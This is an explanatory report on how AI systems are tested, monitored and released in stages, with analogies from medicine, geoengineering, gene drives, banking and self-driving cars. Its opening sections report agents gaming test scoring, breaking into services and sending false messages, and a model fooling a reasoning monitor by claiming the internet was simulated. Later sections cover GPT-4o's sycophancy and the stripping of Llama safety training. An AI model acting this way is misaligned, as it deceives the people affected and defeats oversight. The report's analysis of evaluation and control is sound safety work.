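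Read-only access lets an agent see real files or web pages without changing them. This is realistic enough to test how an agent does research or drafts a plan. It is less useful for tasks where each action affects what happens next. For example, an agent can try to send an email, but nobody will answer. Private information could still leak if the agent can also communicate with outsiders. Saved copies of files and pages reduce that risk, but they go out of date. Testers must also leave out any page that describes the test, or agents may study the scoring, as OpenAI's agents did.

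Testers can measure hacking skill much better on an isolated network than in a simulation, because the network contains real software with real flaws. However, it has no outsiders for an agent to contact. If AISI had sealed its network, no maintainer would have received false messages, but AISI would not have learned that the agent would send them. Testers could hire people to play the maintainers, much as medical researchers try a system on actors before patients. They would still need to keep the agents apart, and any service that connects the network to the outside could undo the isolation. Anthropic therefore asks its partners to have the model try to escape before the evaluation, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

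Live monitoring is the most realistic option because the agent can use real tools until it attempts something forbidden. Anthropic's new monitor then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the task ends there, a tester would see the agent's first false message but not whether it would have gone on to invent more identities.

The monitor also has to be accurate and fast. Anthropic says that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. But another type, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's argument that the internet was simulated. OpenAI's agents exchanged an average of nearly 300 messages and files every half hour, so a person given 30 minutes to assess an alert could be far too late. An automatic block is safer, as long as the developer does not accidentally train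 the model to evade it. Anthropic says it modified the version it uses during training for this reason.

Even with a good monitor, a test on the open internet exposes people to risk without their consent. Testers can answer many questions first in simulations and on isolated networks, which leaves fewer reasons to take that risk.

### Risk before release

OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a rule that required testing only before release would not have applied to it.

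METR had warned about this kind of gap in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that tests just before release suit products that mainly endanger their customers, while a powerful AI model can endanger the public as soon as it exists. Before those tests take place, thieves might steal the model, employees might misuse it, or it might act against its developer's wishes during training or internal use. METR still thinks testing before release is probably necessary, but it also wants developers to forecast dangerous abilities before training, test for them before widespread internal use, secure their models against theft and monitor how staff use them.

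The 2026 incidents support part of this argument. The first signs at OpenAI came from training runs in May, on tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the files it needed, so it tried to break into the software service. But the incidents are not evidence about theft or misuse by employees, and they don't show models pursuing long-term aims of their own, since the agents were mostly trying to pass their assigned tasks or help other agents pass theirs.

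Testing earlier might not have been enough. Anthropic says its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found in Mythos 5. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution, so running the same audits months earlier would have left the same gap. Developers can also work on the causes during training, when a model rewarded for cheating may learn to cheat elsewhere. In April 2026, before it knew about any of the incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the task sets it was using, for problems including broken tasks and rewards for cheating, and put them back into use only after fixing them.

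## Effects that appear only at the scale of a society

Some effects of an AI system depend on how many people use it. A small trial cannot show these effects, even if it is fully contained and its conditions closely match real use.

### When one person's gain depends on other people

A randomised trial measures a system's effect correctly only if giving the system to one person does not change what happens to another. Statisticians call such effects on other people "interference". For example, vaccinating half a village also protects the other half, because the disease has fewer people to spread through. Comparing the two halves therefore makes the vaccine look less useful than it is. Interference can also make a product look more useful than it is.

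Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 similar jobs, and a letter written by AI gives an applicant twice the chance of someone without one. If *k* applicants have AI letters and everyone else has a chance *c*, the chances must add up to the 100 jobs:

*k* × 2*c* + (1,000 − *k*) × *c* = 100, so *c* = 100 / (1,000 + *k*)

| Applicants with an AI letter | Chance of a job with one | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|
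| 0 | not applicable | 10% |
| 10 | 19.8% | 9.9% |
| 500 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 10% | not applicable |

A trial that gave the tool to ten applicants would show a gain of almost ten percentage points, but once everyone has the tool, each applicant's chance returns to 10%. A larger trial would not correct the mistake. With 500 people in each group, applicants with the tool would still have twice the chance of those without it, and the comparison would not show that half of the gap is a loss to the people without the tool.

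More generally, let *Y*(*t*, *s*) be an applicant's chance of getting a job, where *t* is 1 with an AI letter and 0 without, and *s* is the share of all applicants who have one. The trial measures *Y*(1, *s*) − *Y*(0, *s*). The tool's effect on applicants as a group is *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0), which here is 10% − 10%, or zero.

Researchers can measure interference by randomising whole markets as well as people. In a study published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues did this with a French programme that helped educated young people look for work. They divided the country into 235 local areas and varied the share of eligible job seekers offered help in each area, from none to all. They could then compare job seekers who got no help in areas where many others did with job seekers in areas where nobody got help. The programme's gains came partly at the expense of job seekers who did not get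 help. This design needs areas that are fairly separate from one another, so researchers could not use it to study how a chatbot changes a country's politics, because the whole country is a single area.

### Cover letters on a job platform

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com, a website where employers advertise short-term jobs, gave some of its paying members a tool that writes a cover letter in one click. Employers could not see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analysed more than five million applications from before and after the launch. Access was not random, so they compared the change in results for workers who had access with the change for workers who did not.

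Access made letters match the job advertisement 19% more closely on a measure of shared keywords. It also raised a worker's chance of hearing back by 0.38 percentage points, from a base of 7.37%. Cui and colleagues call this second gain suggestive because it does not hold under plausible changes to their assumptions.

The change in the whole market was much clearer. A well-matched letter had been a good sign that an employer would reply, but this relationship weakened by 52% after the launch. It weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool, so workers who tailored their own letters apparently lost some of the benefit, although some of them may have used ChatGPT, which the platform could not detect. Employers gave 22% more weight to reputation scores based on past jobs, which may favour established workers over newcomers. The share of jobs filled and the wages paid did not change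 noticeably in the first five months.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that comparing workers with and without access has the same weakness as the invented trial. They argue that the market-wide changes probably affected both groups about equally, since the groups had previously written similar letters and won jobs at similar rates. If so, the small gain in replies is the advantage of having the tool in a market where many others also have it, and is not evidence that workers as a group are better off.

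### Better stories that resemble one another

A collective loss can sometimes be detected without studying a whole society. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which 293 people wrote very short stories. Writers were randomly assigned to work alone, with access to one story idea from GPT-4, or with access to up to five. Six hundred readers rated the stories. Those by writers with access to up to five ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty than stories written alone, and 9% higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might want the story. But stories written with AI ideas were roughly 10% more similar to one another. According to *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), the least creative writers gained most, and writers tended to anchor on the model's suggestions.

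Doshi and Hauser could find this loss of variety in a small experiment because they compared the stories with each other as well as rating each one. Anyone running a trial of a writing tool can do the same with almost no extra work. The experiment could not show how writers and readers would respond over time. Readers might tire of similar stories and start to reward unusual ones, or publishers might come to expect the AI style. The participants also all used the same model, which probably made their stories more alike than if they had chosen among several.

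Other studies have found similar effects, with exceptions. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes Riedl and Bogert's study of 52,000 chess players, in which feedback from AI improved individual play while players across the platform converged on similar openings. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports a finding by Moon, Green and Kushlev that an essay by a person added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as one by GPT-4. Because GPT-4 wrote its essays alone, this comparison exaggerates the effect of people using AI only for help. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which pools earlier experiments, finds more uniform work only in some settings. The design of the tool may also matter. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes varying the character that the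 AI adopts.

### Society as a laboratory

Effects like these give critics another reason to call the release of a technology an experiment on the public. Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer made a similar argument in the 1990s, mainly about technologies whose risks nobody can predict in a laboratory. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental when people have little experience of operating it. By this definition, a technology can stop being experimental in some respects but not others. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, for example, but have very little experience of storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

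Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but do not know what it will do to society. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is hard. The cover letters illustrate both problems. When ten applicants in a thousand have the tool, each of the others loses a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small for any trial to detect. When nearly everyone has it, the effect is plain, but an applicant who stops using the tool while the others keep it falls behind.

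One response to the dilemma is to try harder to predict the effects. Van de Poel thinks this has limits, partly because it draws attention to dramatic but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny robots that consume the planet. He prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and correct it. Drawing on the codes that govern medical research, he sets out sixteen conditions for doing this responsibly:

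| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks first; monitor the effects while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks as far as reasonable; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine society's resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
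| Respecting autonomy | Inform the subjects; get approval from a democratically legitimate body; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, or give them extra protection or benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; make harm reversible, or compensate for it |

Requiring individual consent would give every affected person a veto, so approval by a legitimate body takes its place. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can meet several of the other conditions, since it can monitor the system and switch it off. Withdrawal is much harder to offer, because someone who never uses AI can still be competing for jobs against applicants who do, with employers who no longer read cover letters carefully.

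Calling a release to everyone an experiment can also be misleading, because the release has no control group and the company may not record its effects on society. Using the word might even give the company too much credit, by suggesting that someone will learn from whatever goes wrong.

Van de Poel concedes much of this. He writes that these social experiments have no clearly identifiable, scientifically trained experimenter, and that society learns from them by trial and error. He calls an ordinary release a *de facto* experiment and wants people to make it a deliberate one. His conditions are therefore more convincing as requirements for a release than as a description of what companies already do. Freelancer.com came fairly close to meeting them by accident, because it limited the tool to certain members and kept records that researchers could later study. A developer could plan to limit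 access and keep such records.

### Solar geoengineering

Some scientists have proposed cooling the Earth by spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight. Alan Robock and three colleagues argued in *Science* in 2010 that nobody can test this without doing it at full scale.

They argue that a small test can't show how the droplets would behave in a real programme. An aircraft can release a little gas into clean air and measure what forms in the first minutes or hours, but a real programme would keep adding gas to an existing cloud, where theory predicts that the droplets would grow larger and reflect less sunlight. They also argue that a small test's effect on the climate would be hard to distinguish from natural variation in the weather. In 1991 the volcano Pinatubo put 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet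 cooled by about half a degree. Eruptions of 1.5 and about 2 million tonnes in 2008 and 2009 had no effect that anyone could distinguish from ordinary variation. A test large enough to measure would also be large enough to weaken the monsoon rains on which more than two billion people depend, and stopping it suddenly would make temperatures rise fast.

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied with climate simulations. They suggested switching a weaker dimming of sunlight on and off and looking for climate changes that followed the same rhythm. A ten-year test at about a tenth of the strength needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide could show, with 90% confidence, that the temperature response to the full strength was no more than 1.5°C above the estimate. That is a loose bound, because the model's temperature response to doubled carbon dioxide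 is only 2.2°C.

MacMynowski and colleagues accept that regional rainfall would take decades to measure and that no short test can reveal slow changes in the oceans. A short test can also exaggerate a harm. In their model, the change in Indian rainfall for each degree of cooling was six times as large when the dimming varied over two years as when it varied over 64. They also admit that people could fairly call such a test a small deployment.

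A more recent reply, *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026), proposes stages modelled on the phases of drug trials. Models and laboratory work would come first, followed by the release of about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide to study how droplets form and grow, and then a larger release to study how winds carry them. Only then would slow cooling of the planet begin, and it could be paused. At each of the later steps, independent people would judge the evidence against criteria set in advance. The plan would take at least ten years and $370 million. Gruener's organisation, Reflective, promotes this research and estimates that the 10-tonne stage would reduce the uncertainty about cooling by roughly a quarter.

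Campaigners oppose even the early steps. Church (2026), in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, argues that only prolonged, large-scale use of solar geoengineering could reveal its effects, and that more research risks making the technology seem normal. Redmond Roche and colleagues, in *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments* (2026), challenge the division of experiments into only "small" and "large". POST's briefing for the British Parliament, *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, includes an intermediate category for releases of up to 1,000 tonnes.

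Robock's claim still holds for the effects people would care about most, such as failed harvests, because Gruener's final stage is a slow deployment. The claim is too strong for the steps that lead to those effects. AI developers can divide their questions similarly. A small experiment can test whether an employer can tell a good applicant from a bad one when both have AI letters. Only observation of a real market can show whether employers then stop reading letters and hire people they already know. Researchers can also look for places where heavy use arrived early, such as Freelancer.com, which are the equivalent of volcanoes.

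### Gene drives

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic change that copies itself onto the other chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Researchers hope to use drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported that a drive that makes females sterile had wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations.

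A small field trial of a gene drive might not stay small. If copying always works and the drive does its carriers no harm, the share of normal genes is squared in every generation. If 1% of the genes carry the drive at first, the normal share falls from 99% to about 8% (0.99 to the power of 256) after eight generations, which can take mosquitoes less than a year. Releasing a tenth as many insects would delay this by only three or four generations. Real drives copy imperfectly and often harm their carriers, but the calculation shows why releasing only a few insects gives less protection than starting a drug trial with only a few people.

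The World Health Organization recommends that researchers test genetically modified mosquitoes in phases, starting in the laboratory, then moving to confined or small field trials, larger releases to measure the effect on disease, and finally long-term surveillance. Researchers can also begin with insects that carry no gene drive. In 2019 the Target Malaria project released several thousand sterile males in a village in Burkina Faso to study how long they lived and how far they moved. Because the insects left no descendants, the release could not show how a gene drive would spread.

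Self-limiting designs are a compromise. A "daisy-chain" drive splits the machinery into parts, such as A, B and C, where C helps B spread and B helps A spread. Nothing helps C, so it gradually disappears from the population. B then stops spreading, and later A does too. Researchers could therefore try a drive in one area with less risk that it would spread across a continent, but they would still be uncertain how a version without the limit would behave.

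AI developers could likewise build the limit into the release instead of relying on somebody to intervene later. They might give an agent access that expires unless they renew it, or cap the number of copies that can operate in one market. These limits work only while the developer controls the system.

### Bank stress tests

Bank supervisors can't cause a financial crisis to find out which banks would survive it, so they run stress tests. They write a scenario, use models to estimate each bank's losses, and check whether its capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, would stay above a minimum. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve tested 19 large financial companies and found that ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion more capital. The Fed's 2025 scenario had unemployment rising to 10% and house prices falling by a third.

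A stress test covers only the crises its designers specify. Rising interest rates cut the value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds, and the bank collapsed in March 2023 after frightened depositors withdrew their money. It was not yet due for the Federal Reserve's stress test, which would probably have missed the danger anyway because the main scenarios at the time assumed a recession with low interest rates. Many stress tests also assess banks largely one at a time. In a real crisis, a bank that sells its assets in a hurry lowers the value of other banks' assets, which is another case of interference.

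Regulators could ask similar questions about AI, such as what would happen to hospitals if a model that half of them rely on gave the same wrong advice on the same day, or what would happen to hiring if nine in ten applicants used AI to write their letters. Economists have already tried to answer the second kind of question. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert modeled Freelancer.com's market before language models were common, then calculated how hiring would change if writing an application took no effort. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) tries to predict how the variety of creative work will change under different designs. Bank supervisors have decades of records on how loans fail in a recession, but models of AI's effects on society have no comparable data, so they are better for finding weak points than for deciding whether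 a system passes or fails.

### Publishing a model's weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot make people use it or delete the old one. Users can also alter the model. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

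Publishing weights is hard to reverse, like releasing a gene drive that has no built-in limit. Weights do not copy themselves, and old models may fade from ordinary use as most people move to better ones, but a few attackers would need only one copy. Publication therefore makes two of van de Poel's conditions, the ability to stop and the reversibility of harm, very hard to meet. It also worsens the later half of Collingridge's dilemma, because the developer could not withdraw the model even if everybody agreed that it should.

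Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine its internal workings and repeat one another's experiments. Much of what is known about rare failures, and about models recognizing that they are being tested, comes from open models. A developer can at first offer the model only through its own servers, which keeps some of these benefits while the developer learns more. But customers cannot retrain the model that way, so months of safe use provide little evidence of what people will do with the weights.

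For this reason, developers need to test altered versions before they publish. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that the result stayed below its own threshold for high risk. But attackers can use better methods that they invent after the release. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported on a design that is closer to self-limiting. They filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data, and the model then resisted attempts to teach it the subject with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The model could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so an attacker might get around the limit by connecting the model to a good search tool.

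## Staged release, monitoring and withdrawal

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can widen access in steps, and go back a step if something goes wrong. This staged release is useful for risks that appear only in use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale use can settle how safe a self-driving car is, but uncertainty about its safety is a reason not to allow large-scale use. Staged release addresses this by accepting a small risk to learn whether a larger one is justified.

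The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the first group. It should be small and easy to contact, and its members should be able to recover from the system's mistakes. If the developer picks them at random, it can compare them with everyone else.
2. Decide which outcomes to watch and how to collect them.
3. Fix in advance the result that will stop the expansion, and the result that will reverse it.
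4. Run the stage for long enough that a harm would show, then widen access and repeat.

The rule of three shows how fast a developer can safely widen access. If 3,000 uses pass without a serious harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.1%, and at that rate a next stage of 30,000 uses would cause about 30 harms. The number of harms at the upper bound depends only on how many times larger the next stage is, so a stage twice as large as the first would cause about six.

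### From safety drivers to open service

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, introduces its driverless taxis to a new city in stages. The cars first drive with a specialist behind the wheel, then without one but carrying only employees. Waymo then opens the service to members of the public who have joined a list, and finally to anyone with the app. In Houston, it carried more than 100,000 riders from its list between February and August 2026 before opening the service to everyone.

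The first stage protects people only if the specialist is paying attention. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

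The safety driver should have braked, but she was watching a television programme on her phone. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and although a camera recorded the drivers, managers rarely checked the footage. People find it hard to keep watching a machine when they almost never have to intervene, so human supervision tends to weaken as the system improves.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. In an earlier edition of Waymo's figures, covering 170.7 million miles, its cars had about three of these serious crashes, compared with the roughly 38 that human drivers would have had.

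Waymo compared its crashes with police records from the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raised the injury figures for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The company has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that US law requires it to file, so outsiders can repeat the analysis. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The figures also count deaths together with serious injuries, which are far more common, so they cannot be used to answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths.

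### How much confidence past safe use gives

Anyone deciding whether to widen a release wants to know how likely the next stage is to go well, given that the previous ones did. Suppose a system has had *n* uses without a failure, the next stage will have *m* uses, and each use independently has the same unknown chance *p* of failing.

The simplest assumption is a uniform prior, which means that before the first use, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of *k* uses without a failure is then the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over all those values, which is 1/(*k* + 1). To find the chance that the next *m* uses go well given that the first *n* did, divide the chance of *n* + *m* clean uses by the chance of *n*:

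(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 1,000 clean uses, the chance that the next 100 will also be clean is 91%. That chance falls to about 50% for the next 1,000 uses and 9% for the next 10,000.

This changes greatly if the system might be so well made that it effectively never fails. Let *P* be the prior probability of that, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other failure rates. The formula becomes

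[*P* + (1 − *P*)/(*n* + *m* + 1)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)/(*n* + 1)]

With *P* at only 10%, the chance that a second 1,000 uses will be clean rises from 50% to 99.6%. That is suspiciously high, and it results from the uniform assumption, which implies that a faulty system would typically fail about half the time. On that assumption, 1,000 clean uses appear to rule out nearly all faulty systems, but a real fault may cause failures much less often.

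Zhao and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that the usual Bayesian method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which assessors can seldom justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors make only one or two statements that they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand." The method then calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those statements.

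Suppose the assessor will state only *P*. The worst case puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate. If a system with that rate has a chance *y* of getting through the first *n* uses, the chance that another *n* will be clean is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*y*²] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*y*]

This is lowest when *y* = √*P*/(1 + √*P*), where it equals 2√*P*/(1 + √*P*). The table compares the two methods for a system with 1,000 clean past uses and 1,000 future uses.

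| Prior chance that the system never fails | Chance of 1,000 more clean uses, other rates equally likely | Same chance in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | near 0 |
| 1% | 95.5% | 18% |
| 10% | 99.6% | 48% |
| 50% | 99.95% | 83% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 97% |

In the 10% row, the worst case is a system that fails about once in 700 uses. It has a 24% chance of completing its first 1,000 uses without a failure and would probably fail during the next 1,000.

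*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this method to staged release. It calculates a "confidence horizon", the amount of further use before the risk of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. In the paper's first version (2021), an assessor who wants 95% confidence and starts with *P* at 50% can approve only a fifth as much further use as the system has already had. To approve an equal amount, the assessor must start with *P* at 82%.

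A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. Suppose *P* is 50% and a fleet of constant size has driven safely for a year. The next month adds only a twelfth to its past driving, so even in the worst case the chance that the month will be safe is about 98%. If the fleet doubles every month, each month adds about as much driving as all the previous months together, and the worst-case chance stays at 83% however long the fleet has driven safely.

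The method cannot supply *P*, which has to come from the design and from earlier tests. Bishop and colleagues contrast a car sold to millions of people with a lorry in an open mine, which has a simple task in a closed area. The hospital's letter-sorter is more like the lorry. Nobody could justify assuming even a 1% chance that a general chatbot never gives a harmful answer. A developer might justify assuming a 1% chance that it never commits one particular catastrophic act, but only with good laboratory evidence.

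Early use is much better at exposing gross mistakes than at confirming very low failure rates. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) considered a system with a claimed failure rate of one in ten million. If there is a 10% chance that the claim is wrong and the real rate is one in a hundred, the overall chance of failure per use is about one in a thousand, and almost all of that comes from the possible mistake. A system that bad would almost certainly fail within its first 1,000 uses. A small, closely watched first stage can therefore remove most of this risk, though it cannot confirm the claimed rate.

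### A new road or a new version

These calculations assume that the system and its conditions stay the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much evidence a failure-free record provides when conditions change. In its example, a car has driven in a city through winter and will now drive there in summer, when difficult situations make up 9% of driving instead of 14%. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under the paper's assumptions, 1,000 situations handled without failure in winter provide about as much evidence as 120 in summer.

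So the record loses nearly nine-tenths of its value, even though the software is the same and the new conditions are probably easier. Further winter driving would add little, because the assessor's remaining doubt about summer limits the result. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes earlier studies that apply similar methods to new versions of the software, if there are grounds for thinking the new version is an improvement. Those grounds need to be independent of the developer's own view, because developers nearly always think a new version is an improvement.

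Waymo's move onto freeways shows what can happen when a system moves into harder conditions. Its long record came mainly from city streets, and the figures for human drivers it compares itself with exclude freeways. Waymo began freeway rides in three areas in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused them because of problems with construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The rides resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

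On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Three had entered a closed construction zone, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway service nationwide. It filed a recall for the closed-lane fault on 19 November while still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

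The system of stages worked in one respect. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these freeway incidents, so the regulator acted on a warning sign before any worker was killed. It also withdrew only freeway service, and Waymo continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on other streets. But the July restart had relied on a fix that had been used very little on freeways. Similarly, Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations that US regulators are now examining came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations for such violations since March 2026.

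Regulators have to watch both the number and the rate of such events. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

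OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, with some questions about subjects such as suicide and health. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers'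 impressions and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a proper first stage with a comparison group, but it measured the wrong outcome. Flattery makes people like a model more, so the fault raised the model's score instead of lowering it. A larger test with the same endpoint would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The company could have caught the problem by testing the model on a fixed set of conversations in which the user is wrong or about to do something rash, and counting how often it agreed.

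Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. Under OpenAI's published rules, the model was not supposed to be sycophantic. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to be willing to block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early. Volunteers who enjoy trying new software may notice changes that others miss, but they do not represent users in a crisis well.

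OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because the old version was still available and few people had grown attached to the new one. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Some described the old model as a friend. A developer that may need to withdraw a model should plan for users who depend on it, much as doctors reduce the dose of some drugs gradually.

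### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first tried staged release with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use for fake news and spam. In February 2019 it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between stages, the company looked for misuse and worked with universities that studied how convincing the text was and whether software could detect it. When it published the full model, it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far.

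Because OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, it could delay each stage of the release but not undo it. It also could not fully control how long the stages lasted, since others could build the model themselves. In August 2019, two graduate students announced that they had built their own copy of the full model. From GPT-3 in 2020 onwards, OpenAI kept its main models on its own servers and admitted customers from a waiting list, so it could cut off a user or change the model later.

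Developers now also limit access according to what a model can do. In April 2026, Anthropic announced it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

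GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls "critical". On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began giving it to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users and other customers would follow "over the coming days" (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its hacking abilities in full.

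These arrangements give defenders time, but they are not good tests of how the public will use a model. Security engineers will find more technical weaknesses than ordinary users would, but will learn almost nothing about how the model affects a lonely teenager. The time is also limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), estimates that models with published weights are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. Organisations that have not repaired their software when those models catch up may face attackers who have similar tools and whom no developer can cut off.

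### Watching for harm after release

Drug regulators have long monitored products in use. After the thalidomide disaster, Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected side effects, and patients can now report them too. In the United States, a drug company must tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning about it, but most doctors do not have to report reactions.

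Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that reporting schemes typically missed 94% of side effects. Reports also do not show how many people took the drug without trouble, so regulators compare the reports about one drug with those about others. If liver failure appears in 5% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about all others, this fivefold difference is a reason to investigate. It is not an estimate of the risk, because publicity about a side effect can produce a burst of reports.

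Such schemes are best at finding rare, distinctive injuries that appear soon after a dose, such as the bowel blockages caused by the first rotavirus vaccine. They are much worse at detecting an increase in a common condition. Merck's painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but a doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, five years after its launch, when a randomised trial of another possible use showed the danger.

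AI incident reporting has the same weaknesses and is less organised. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news stories, so it misses most incidents that journalists don't cover. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the law covers dangers such as loss of control of a model and theft of its weights that leads to injury. An update like GPT-4o's would be unlikely to qualify. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. But developers can report only the incidents they know about, and hospitals rarely ask patients about chatbots, although they ask every patient about medicines. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues still list shared incident reporting among the subjects that need more research.

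A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it, which is a great advantage over a drug company. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had caught hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding tool against about 30 organisations. It banned their accounts and warned the victims. In October, OpenAI had estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. At 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week.

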